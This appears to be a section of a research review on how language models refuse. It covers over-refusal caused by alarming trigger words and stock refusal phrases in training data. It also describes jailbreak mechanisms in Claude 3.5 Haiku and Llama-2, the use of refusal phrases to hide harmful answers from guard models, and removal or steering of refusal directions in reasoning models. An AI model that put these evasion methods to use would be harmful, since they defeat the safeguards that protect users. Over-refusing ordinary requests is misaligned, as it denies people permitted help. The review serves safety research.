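Finishing a sentence is useful in almost every answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the features for grammar and consistency as normally helpful but a weakness in this case. These features don't stand in for a judgement of harm the way a forbidden word or a command might. Lyu and colleagues call this habit of finishing a sentence autoregressive consistency.

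Haiku's tendency to wait for a new sentence before refusing is harder to classify. Grammar didn't require the wait, since Haiku sometimes turned an unfinished sentence into a refusal. Training examples usually put refusals at the start of a sentence, so the model may have learned to treat that position as a cue for refusing. If so, its dependence on a sentence boundary is partly a shortcut, even though coherence is a useful habit. The interventions show that Haiku depends on the boundary, but not how it learned to do so.

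The two failures also need different fixes. Recognizing the harmful request earlier would have prevented the instructions altogether, while stopping more readily would only have shortened them. Recovery training, which gives a model practice at abandoning a harmful answer, addresses the delay after recognition but would not help a model that hadn't yet connected the topic with the request.

### What the graph leaves out

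Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They describe the case studies as evidence that a mechanism exists in a particular context, not that it is common. Changing one word of the disguised phrase made Haiku likely to refuse before giving any instructions, so even very similar jailbreaks may work differently.

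The replacement model is also an imperfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their method on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement with the most features matched the original's most likely next word on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident. Adding error nodes makes the output match on a chosen prompt but doesn't explain the missing computation. For one disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers could not find the source of the refusal.

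Two other gaps affect the bomb example. The graphs show where attention moved information but not why, and attention appears central to both of Haiku's failures. The graphs also show only active features, so they could not explain why the refusal features stayed inactive after Haiku wrote the word. The researchers had to form a hypothesis from the direct request and test it separately.

A later online essay, *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, raises a more basic problem. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the transcoder gave the right output but replaced a process of several steps with a sum of one-step processes. The usual penalty for active features encouraged this. The exact chain of features in Haiku may therefore be wrong even where the overall account is right. The changes to Haiku's answers are the strongest evidence, since they come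 from the real model.

Anthropic estimated that understanding even a successful graph takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the full mechanism is far more complicated than any short account of it. Researchers studying Llama-2's forbidden words reached a similar conclusion about the mechanism they examined.

### Thirty jailbreak attempts on Llama-2

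In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (July 2026), Wagle, Uddin and colleagues looked for a pattern across more prompts. They paired 30 jailbreak attempts with harmless prompts and built attribution graphs for both. The abstract mentions several models, but all the jailbreak results come from Llama-2-7B-chat. Only four of the 30 attempts succeeded.

The researchers compared the graphs in four ways, and only one comparison was significantly related to success. They called it path rerouting. For a path p through the harmless prompt's graph, they multiplied the edge weights along it to get A(p), then measured how much that product changed under attack:

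R(p) = |A_attack(p) − A_harmless(p)| / A_harmless(p)

They averaged this over the 20 strongest paths. The average had a correlation of 0.461 with success (p = 0.010). Among 11 prompts that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, a threshold of 0.8 separated the four successes from the seven failures. But the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results, and four successes is a very small sample.

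The correlation did not hold up well in further tests. The main analysis covered only the first six of the model's 32 layers. When Wagle and colleagues extended it to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. They attributed this to poor imitation of the middle layers, but the original six had the same problem, with the features explaining only 21% of the variation in one layer and 44% in another, according to their table. On 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the rerouting score was zero every time because the two graphs had no paths in common.

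The graphs also connected features only within the same token position, so they could not show information moving from one word to another. In Haiku, that movement connected "make" with "bomb". A large rerouting score could mean that the attack had changed how the model handled harm, or just that the two prompts were about different things.

To test causation, the researchers switched off the three features that had become most active in each of the four successful attacks. None of the four answers changed to a refusal. The paper attributes this to the effect being spread over many features, and the three removed accounted for only about 15% of the newly active signal. The researchers may equally have picked features that were active but unimportant. These results contradict the abstract's claim that targeted interventions made the model more robust.

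The Haiku study therefore provides the stronger evidence about mechanism, even though it covers one successful jailbreak, because its interventions changed the answer as predicted. Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) now lets researchers outside Anthropic train cross-layer transcoders, build graphs and run interventions. A useful next study would repeat the "make a bomb" and new-sentence interventions on many disguised requests and several open models, using harmless requests in the same disguise as controls.

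## Trigger words in requests and refusal phrases in answers

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to connect "make" with "bomb" before it refused the disguised request. Many chat models have refused harmless requests because of a single alarming word. A likely cause is training data in which some words appear mostly in harmful requests, which are paired with refusals.

Guard models, which check the requests sent to other models and the answers those models give, can learn a similar rule. In their training data, an answer that contains a refusal phrase is almost always harmless, so a guard may learn to treat the phrase as proof of safety. It will then miss an answer that contains both the phrase and harmful instructions.

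### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of over-refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions worded like harmful ones. Some use a word with two meanings, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others use violent words in a harmless setting, such as a video game. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions.

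With its original system prompt, Llama-2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the rates were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 questions, and 13 of those were about private details of fictional characters.

Llama-2 with its system prompt refused 24 of the 25 questions that had a harmless setting. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it acknowledged the setting but still declined to help with harming people "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting, meaning oversensitivity to certain words.

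Commercial models have improved a lot since then. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found that six of them scored close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests. Smaller open models still do poorly on harder tests. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the 1,319 harmless requests in the hard part of OR-Bench, a later and much larger test.

### The effect of a single word

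That last figure comes from *Which Words a Model Fears*, in which Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much individual words affect refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They first added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each of 130 requests, which raised refusals by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the inserted word as the one that didn't belong when asked in a separate chat. Even on requests where it did so reliably, inserting the word raised refusals by 19 to 33 points, depending on its position. But an extra word can change what a request seems to ask for. When the researchers added ten of the most alarming words to harmless requests, almost all the refusals treated the word as part of the request.

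Replacing a word with a synonym is a cleaner test because the meaning stays the same. In harmless requests that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful association cut refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points.

The same kind of replacement also cut refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points. Sensitivity to a word can therefore cause a model both to refuse harmless requests and to miss harmful ones.

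These models still refused most of the requests they had refused before the word was replaced, so the word was only part of what they reacted to. The answers to the reworded harmful requests were also only slightly more harmful, by at most 4 points on an automated judge's scale. For about a quarter of the harmful requests, the word had no synonym without a harmful association. Language models, not people, checked that the replacements kept the meaning.

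To compare words across the vocabulary, Zhang and colleagues looked for their effect in the residual stream just before the answer. They paired each of 24 harm words with a neutral word and added both, separately, to each of 96 requests. For each request and pair, they computed

D = (activation with the harm word) − (activation with the neutral word)

The researchers averaged these differences to get a direction. Adding it made the models refuse more and subtracting it made them refuse less, much as with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. They then scored 71,583 words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest.

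Words that name a literary style or tone scored lowest. Adding one cut refusals by 19 points on average for harmful requests, and by 30 for harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. This may partly explain why requests in verse succeed. Words suggesting education, professional work or fiction did not clearly make refusal less likely, although the researchers had guessed that they would.

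In Qwen3.5-4B, the feed-forward blocks in the late layers contributed 73% of the shift, and direct attention to the added word contributed 1%. Removing attention heads that attend to alarming words would therefore probably not fix this model's over-refusal.

Word sensitivity also makes it harder to detect harm from a model's internal activity. *The Illusion of Intent* describes probes that separated malicious from harmless requests perfectly, scoring 1.0 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Once the telltale words were removed, the score fell below 0.10, so the probes usually ranked harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones.

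### What remains when the harm is removed

A harmful request contains a lot of harmless language. Someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video mentions a video, a product and actors, and may begin with "Can you help me". A model trained to refuse this request can learn to associate any of that language with refusing.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless cues refusal triggers. To extract them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep those events but remove the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They then had GPT-4o answer the rewritten request, and tried again if it refused.

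A version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little refused 3.6% of the triggers before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though harmless examples had 80% of the weight in that training. When GPT-4o rewrote the triggers to drop more of the original details, the refusal rate fell to 45.4%.

The fall supports the idea that resemblance to the training requests causes refusals, but it could also have happened because rewriting removed sensitive wording left in the trigger. The same rewriting cut Llama-2's refusals from 22.2% to 3.2% before the model had the new training.

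Xue and colleagues also tried to link the triggers to refusals of everyday questions. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and compared its activations at the last token of each question with its activations for the most similar triggers. They measured cosine similarity and averaged it from layer 15 onwards. Questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers than questions it answered. Similarity therefore predicts over-refusal, but this may be partly circular. The model refused almost all the triggers, and activations near the end of a prompt carry a refusal signal, so any two refused requests may look alike there.

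The proposed fix changes the harmless examples in the training data. Like recovery training, safety fine-tuning usually mixes refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. The harmless examples commonly come from a general dataset such as Alpaca. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 triggers paired with helpful answers. The table gives the modified Llama 3's refusal rates on four kinds of harmless request and the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests.

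| Test | Before safety training | Alpaca as harmless data | Triggers as harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard requests | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests, attack success | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers did much better than Alpaca, but the Alpaca model is a poor standard of comparison because something in its training had made it refuse nearly everything, including 96% of school mathematics problems. The researchers say that the new method brought over-refusal below its level before safety training, but none of the rows above shows this. Their overall averages are also unreliable, since the same untrained model with the same scores averages 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another. They counted refusals by keyword, which misses refusals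 with unusual wording.

A comparison among the triggers is more convincing. When Xue and colleagues trained on rewritten triggers that resembled the harmful requests less, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and to 60.3% with the least similar version. As with the toy refusal rule, harmless examples seem to help most when they share the cue with the harmful requests.

A harmful request and its trigger differ mainly in the words that state the harm, so a model can learn to separate them by detecting those words. It would then rely on a narrower set of bad cues than before, and a harmful request could still succeed by avoiding explicit language. The rise in attack success from 1.4% to 8.0% is consistent with this, although a weaker overall tendency to refuse would have the same effect.

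### The stock phrase in the training answers

The answers in safety data are lopsided too. In one widely used set, 222 of 256 sampled answers opened with a stock refusal phrase and then explained the reason. To test the phrase and the explanation separately, Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the wording of the answers to the harmful requests.

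The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered the harmless requests in XSTest and two sets of harmful requests. A good model would score high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Answers to harmful requests in training | XSTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Thanks for asking, then reasons | 44% | 2% | 4% |
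| Refusal phrase only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal phrase | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the refusal phrase raised the share of harmless requests the model answered from 39% to 71%, and the share of harmful ones only slightly. A fixed thank-you opening, which refuses nothing, did almost as much damage as a refusal phrase, probably because it appeared only in answers to harmful requests. To predict this opening, the model only had to sort requests into two groups, and an alarming word was enough for that. Predicting an explanation of why counterfeiting money is dangerous requires more information about the request.

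Kim and Kim tested this more directly with five common words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of the model, one for each word, and added the refusal phrase only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained that word. They then asked 50 harmless questions about each word.

For each of the five words, the version trained with that word's refusal phrase answered the fewest questions containing the word. If the phrases made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,125, treating the words as independent. But the effects were small. For "steal", the share answered fell from 64% to 52%, a difference of six questions. The phrases also affected questions without the chosen word, as every version trained with a refusal phrase answered fewer questions about money than the version trained without any.

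The advantage of reasons over refusal phrases held in models with up to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples. It also held when the researchers cut each explanation to one sentence, so the length of the answers doesn't explain the advantage. On tests that included jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both reasons and refusal phrases. However, all these models got a small amount of fine-tuning from scratch, and the results may not apply to a chat model that has also had preference training.

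Developers seem to have moved away from stock refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, 72% of which were identical. Refusals from newer models vary more in wording and give reasons.

### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Even when a model gives good reasons for refusing, it still chooses only between complying and declining. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. Its example is a technical question about setting off fireworks electrically. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. Both versions requested the same information, so a full answer to either was equally dangerous.

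Safe-completion training judges the answer. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives the same reward. A general answer with pointers to safety standards could score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score counts useful warnings and alternatives as well as direct help, so the model can get a good reward without giving the dangerous details.

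Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and kept safety about the same when it was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. However, safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers thought the extra failures were probably less severe.

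Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 requests. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison between the two matched versions is better evidence.

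The method reduces the incentive to treat a word in the request as a proxy for harm, since neither score measures whether the model refused. It doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal when the user clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The method also relies on another model to score the answer, and that model could have its own shortcuts.

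### A refusal phrase as proof of safety

Alarming words can mislead guard models as well. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found that guards often depend on keywords associated with their training labels and perform much worse when the mix of keywords changes.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) looked for a cue in the answer. They began with the training data of WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives counts of the example answers to harmful requests in that data.

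| Answer | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10,651 | 0 |
| Complies | 2,294 | 8,341 |

No refusal in the data is labelled harmful, probably because developers often collect harmless answers from aligned models, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. The data contain no answer that refuses in one sentence and gives dangerous instructions in the next.

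A guard that called every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would be right on 89% of these examples. The same rule would be right on 93% of the training examples for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Those examples include 114 harmful refusals out of 19,750.

To see whether guards had learned such a rule, Feng and colleagues added a refusal phrase to harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. They tried three phrases and computed

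failure rate = (harmful answers caught without a phrase but missed with at least one) / (all harmful answers)

Any added text might cause a guard to err, so the researchers repeated the test with three control sentences, including one about the capital of France. The table gives the results for phrases at the start of the answer. The last column shows the failure rate after a repair to seven of the guards.

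| Guard model | Refusal phrase | Control sentence | Refusal phrase after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | – |
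| Nemotron Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | – |

WildGuard's 37.7% is a share of all 282 harmful answers in the test set, but the guard had caught only 190 of them to begin with. The phrases hid about 106 of those 190, or more than half. Allowing three attempts per answer did not inflate the figure, because the most effective phrase alone hid 37.7% of the answers.

The effect grew as the phrase became a more complete refusal. An apology alone hid 7.1% of the harmful answers from WildGuard, an apology with a short statement of inability hid 16.0%, and the full sentence hid 37.7%. The last few words of the sentence, which don't express a refusal on their own, had no effect, so the guard wasn't just reacting to familiar vocabulary.

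Chat models depend most on a refusal at the start of their own answers, but refusal phrases later in an answer also affect guard models. On a second test set, adding a refusal phrase made WildGuard miss 54.8% of harmful answers when the phrase was at the start, 56.4% when it was in the middle, and 59.4% when it was at the end.

A refusal phrase can lead a guard to classify a harmful answer as harmless even when the guard correctly classifies the answer as complying with the request. Feng and colleagues tested this using five of the guards, which give a separate verdict on whether an answer refuses. When a phrase changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, the guard also began to classify the answer as a refusal 61.6% of the time. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was only 18.6%.

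### Training data and model size

The two Nemotron guards had failure rates close to their control rates. Their training data come from Aegis2, a collection that includes 5,200 harmless answers to harmful requests, which its developers added. Some of these answers refuse directly, while others explain the danger, offer other help or change the subject.

Feng and colleagues describe the difference between the groups of guards as consistent with the training data. The comparison can't support much more than that, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. The added answers also don't directly contradict the bad rule that an answer with a refusal phrase is harmless. They show that an answer can be harmless without such a phrase, but the training data still lacks harmful answers that contain one. Retraining one guard with and without such examples would settle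 the question.

Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate averaged 6.3 to 7.5 percentage points higher across two test sets and three positions for the phrase, though two individual comparisons were exceptions. Larger guards may be better at weighing the harmful text against the phrase, but GuardReasoner 8B still failed on 16.0% of answers.

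The researchers inserted the phrases themselves, so these figures don't measure how often an attacker could get a chat model to write a refusal and harmful content together. Models do give such mixed answers, as Haiku did, and recovery training encourages a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. This improves the model, but the late refusal could also make a guard miss the harmful text before it.

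The shortcut can also affect jailbreak research. WildGuard, which classified the answers in Klerings and colleagues' study of sentence form, may undercount attacks in which the model refuses and then complies.

A guard that relies on refusal phrases can also make the opposite error and mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. In WildGuard's training data, 78% of the answers that comply with a harmful request are harmful, so the absence of a refusal is evidence of harm. The guard could therefore misjudge answers that give general information without refusing, which safe-completion training encourages. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but many of the 5,200 answers added to Aegis2 should help prevent it.

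### Removing the shortcut from a guard

The repair, called sparse complementary masking, removes parts of the guard without retraining the rest. Each attention head and feed-forward neuron gets a switch. Turning a switch off moves that component from the guard to a complementary network made up of the removed parts.

An optimiser then chooses the switches. It tries to make the remaining guard give correct verdicts and the complementary network reproduce the mistakes caused by refusal phrases:

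loss = 10 × (error of the remaining guard on correct verdicts) + (error of the complementary network on the mistaken verdicts) + 10 × (share of components removed)

The second term favors removing components that produce the mistake, and the third keeps the number removed small. For most guards, Feng and colleagues used 300 cases in which a phrase had changed the verdict, 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant answers. The final masks removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

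Across the seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The optimisation used phrases only at the start of answers, but the rate also fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for phrases in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% for those at the end. The shortcut therefore seems to use some of the same components wherever the phrase appears. On a test set that the researchers had not used to choose the masks, the average for phrases at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. The two GuardReasoner models improved least.

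The five guards that label refusals still recognised an average of 96.9% of real refusals, down from 98.9%, while the share of harmful answers that a phrase could make them mislabel as refusals fell from 25.3% to 7.7%. Recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety must therefore depend on partly different components.

A low failure rate alone doesn't show that a repair worked, because a guard that never flags anything has no correct flags for an added phrase to reverse. When the researchers allowed the optimiser to remove only neurons from WildGuard, failures fell to zero, but the guard then caught just 30.1% of harmful answers even without an added phrase. Removing only heads left failures at 16.0%. Removing some of each cut failures to 2.9% and raised the share of harmful answers caught from 67.4% to 72.0%.

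On average, the repaired guards caught 76.7% of the harmful answers in the main test set, up from 71.6%. But their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flagged answers that are harmful, hardly changed, which means they also flagged more harmless answers. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published scores imply that the share of flagged answers that were harmful fell from about 70% to 56%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making the guards more likely to flag any answer, which in a chat service would mean blocking more harmless ones.

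## Models that reason before they answer

Researchers found most of these shortcuts in small or old models that answer immediately. A stronger model that reasons first might recognize a harmful request however the user words it. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. The user may never see this text, but the model can attend to all of it while writing the answer.

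Reasoning before answering could prevent some of the earlier failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku connected "make" with "bomb" only after it had started giving instructions, whereas a reasoning model can spell out a disguised request before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example from o1, an early reasoning model. A user encoded a request for payment methods the police couldn't trace and told the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, noticed the trick and weighed the user's instructions against OpenAI's policy. It then refused.

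### Training a model to apply a policy

OpenAI attributes many safety failures to two causes. Ordinary models have to respond instantly, and they have to work out the rules from labelled examples without ever seeing them. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and gives it practice in reasoning about them:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
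2. It puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, gives the model safety-related requests and collects its reasoning and answers. A reward model that can see the policy filters the results.
3. It deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text, so the model has to learn to recall the policy.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with the same reward model helping to score the results.

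The finished o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks and at answering the harmless questions in XSTest. It differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. A related model, o1-preview, was still vulnerable to the past-tense requests described earlier.

The fine-tuning step also trains the model to imitate examples. A model could learn to write text that appears to apply a policy while some simpler cue determines the conclusion.

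Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested deliberative alignment by training six open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the policy-based reasoning of seven other models. The trained models still gave harmful answers, but inconsistently. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, many of the requests that had drawn harmful answers got safe ones more than half the time.

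When the trained model gave harmful answers, its internal activity was also closer to that of the same model before training, which suggests that the training had not fully replaced the old behaviour. Choosing the answer with the least similar activity out of eight cut the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% on three tests, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The method still helped after reinforcement learning. Average scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss minimal. The same guard model filtered the training data and judged the answers, so its errors could have affected both.

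### Where the decision forms

A model that answers immediately has to decide whether to refuse before its first word, but a reasoning model could decide before, during or at the end of its reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for where this decision occurs in four open models. Two small DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B had learned to reason by distillation (training on text written by a larger model), while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had been trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment.

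The researchers collected 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each one, a model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers to follow each chain. A judge model that saw only the request and the answer computed

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two values run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores close to 1.

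If the reasoning had no influence, scores should vary about as much among the answers that follow one chain as among all the answers to a request. If it fully determined the score, every answer after one chain might score 0 and every answer after another 1. The standard deviation would then be 0.5 for the two groups together and 0 within each. The table gives these standard deviations, averaged across requests.

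| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the reduction comes from splitting the answers into small groups. If one answer in 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is 0.196 overall but averages only 0.08 within the five groups, even if the reasoning had no effect. But grouping can't explain the 15-fold drop in gpt-oss-20b, or the requests that a model always refused after one chain of reasoning and always complied with after another. The request was the same each time, so the text of the reasoning must have made the difference.

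Scores for gpt-oss-20b varied little to begin with, largely because it refused consistently. The request may have determined the outcome before the model began reasoning, or the model may have reached the same conclusion by reasoning every time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose 32 requests per model for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after the first sentence, after the second and so on, and had the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome usually stopped varying early, often after a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the variation shrank gradually over the whole chain.

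First sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For a request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model's average score over 15 runs was 0.00 when the first sentence described someone asking for the information and 0.98 when the model treated the question as its own. In the published examples, openings that mentioned a user or someone asking usually led to refusal. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the other DeepSeek model, which had learned from the same larger model.

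This kind of opening is a cue in the model's own text, and it adds no information about harm because the request hasn't changed. The distilled models still have a shallow safeguard, at least on these requests, but it now depends on the first sentence of the reasoning instead of the first words of the answer. Reasoning before answering therefore doesn't remove shortcuts by itself.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. The contrast with gpt-oss-20b is consistent with this explanation, but that model is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

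### Changing the activity and changing the text

The researchers also repeated the experiment by Arditi and colleagues in which deleting one direction stopped refusals. They computed one version of the direction from the template tokens after the request and another from the whole chain of thought. The table gives the share of 487 new requests that each model refused, counting low-scoring answers as refusals.

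| Model | Unmodified | Template direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These are large effects, but the deletion was less effective on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. With the better direction for each model, the average score on these requests was above 0.8 for the DeepSeek models and about 0.6 for the other two. Removing the template direction also left gpt-oss-20b unable to finish about 40% of its chains of thought. Scores on difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%, whereas Llama-3 70B lost almost nothing in the original study.

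Reasoning doesn't always make refusal harder to remove. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) deleted a refusal direction from the reasoning model Qwen3-14B and raised its rate of harmful answers from 11% to 91%.

The template direction comes from activity before the reasoning starts, but Yamaguchi and colleagues deleted it throughout the reasoning and the answer. The deletion could have worked by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning, so its effect doesn't show that the model decides before it starts reasoning.

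In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered its activity away from refusal while keeping, removing or regenerating its reasoning.

| Steering | Reasoning | Requests the model no longer refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, held fixed | 39% |
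| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning evidently helps maintain the refusal, since steering worked only a little more than half as often when that reasoning was kept as when it was removed. Altered reasoning alone reversed 48% of the refusals, so the text has its own influence. But the model still refused in the other 52% of cases, even with reasoning that had usually led to compliance under steering. Something outside the written reasoning must also matter, probably how the model processes the request. The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the table has no result for removing the reasoning without steering.

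Steering worked far better for Yang and colleagues than deletion did for Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose average score was only 0.29 on 24 requests after they removed the template direction from the same model. Steering can push the activity well past neutral, while deletion only removes the signal. The teams also used different requests, and Yang and colleagues measured whether the model refused, not how harmful its answer was.

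### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

A model can also reason its way towards a refusal and then comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's internal activity h at one token:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ converts the result into a probability. The 256 training examples were either refusals of harmful requests or ordinary answers to harmless ones. The probe was more than 95% accurate on new examples.

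The researchers then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, including the two small DeepSeek models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. The score then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which form the fixed template that closes the chain of thought. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

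To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues passed each attention head's output at those final tokens through the probe separately. A small number of heads in the deeper layers pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, compared with 19% to 38% for the unmodified DeepSeek models on two tests. They warn that removing many heads can badly degrade the generated text. They didn't examine the feed-forward blocks.

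The intervention is good evidence that these heads reduce refusals. The evidence is weaker for the researchers' view that the probe's high score during the reasoning represents an intention to refuse. The two halves of the probe's training data differed in subject as well as outcome, so the probe may partly detect harmful subject matter. The models may have represented the harm throughout without ever being about to refuse, which would fit the earlier evidence that chat models represent harm and refusal separately.

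It would also help reconcile the drop with the first-sentence effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A chain of thought that ends in compliance can still discuss the harm at length, which would keep the probe's score high until the end. Running the probe on chains with the two kinds of opening would test this.

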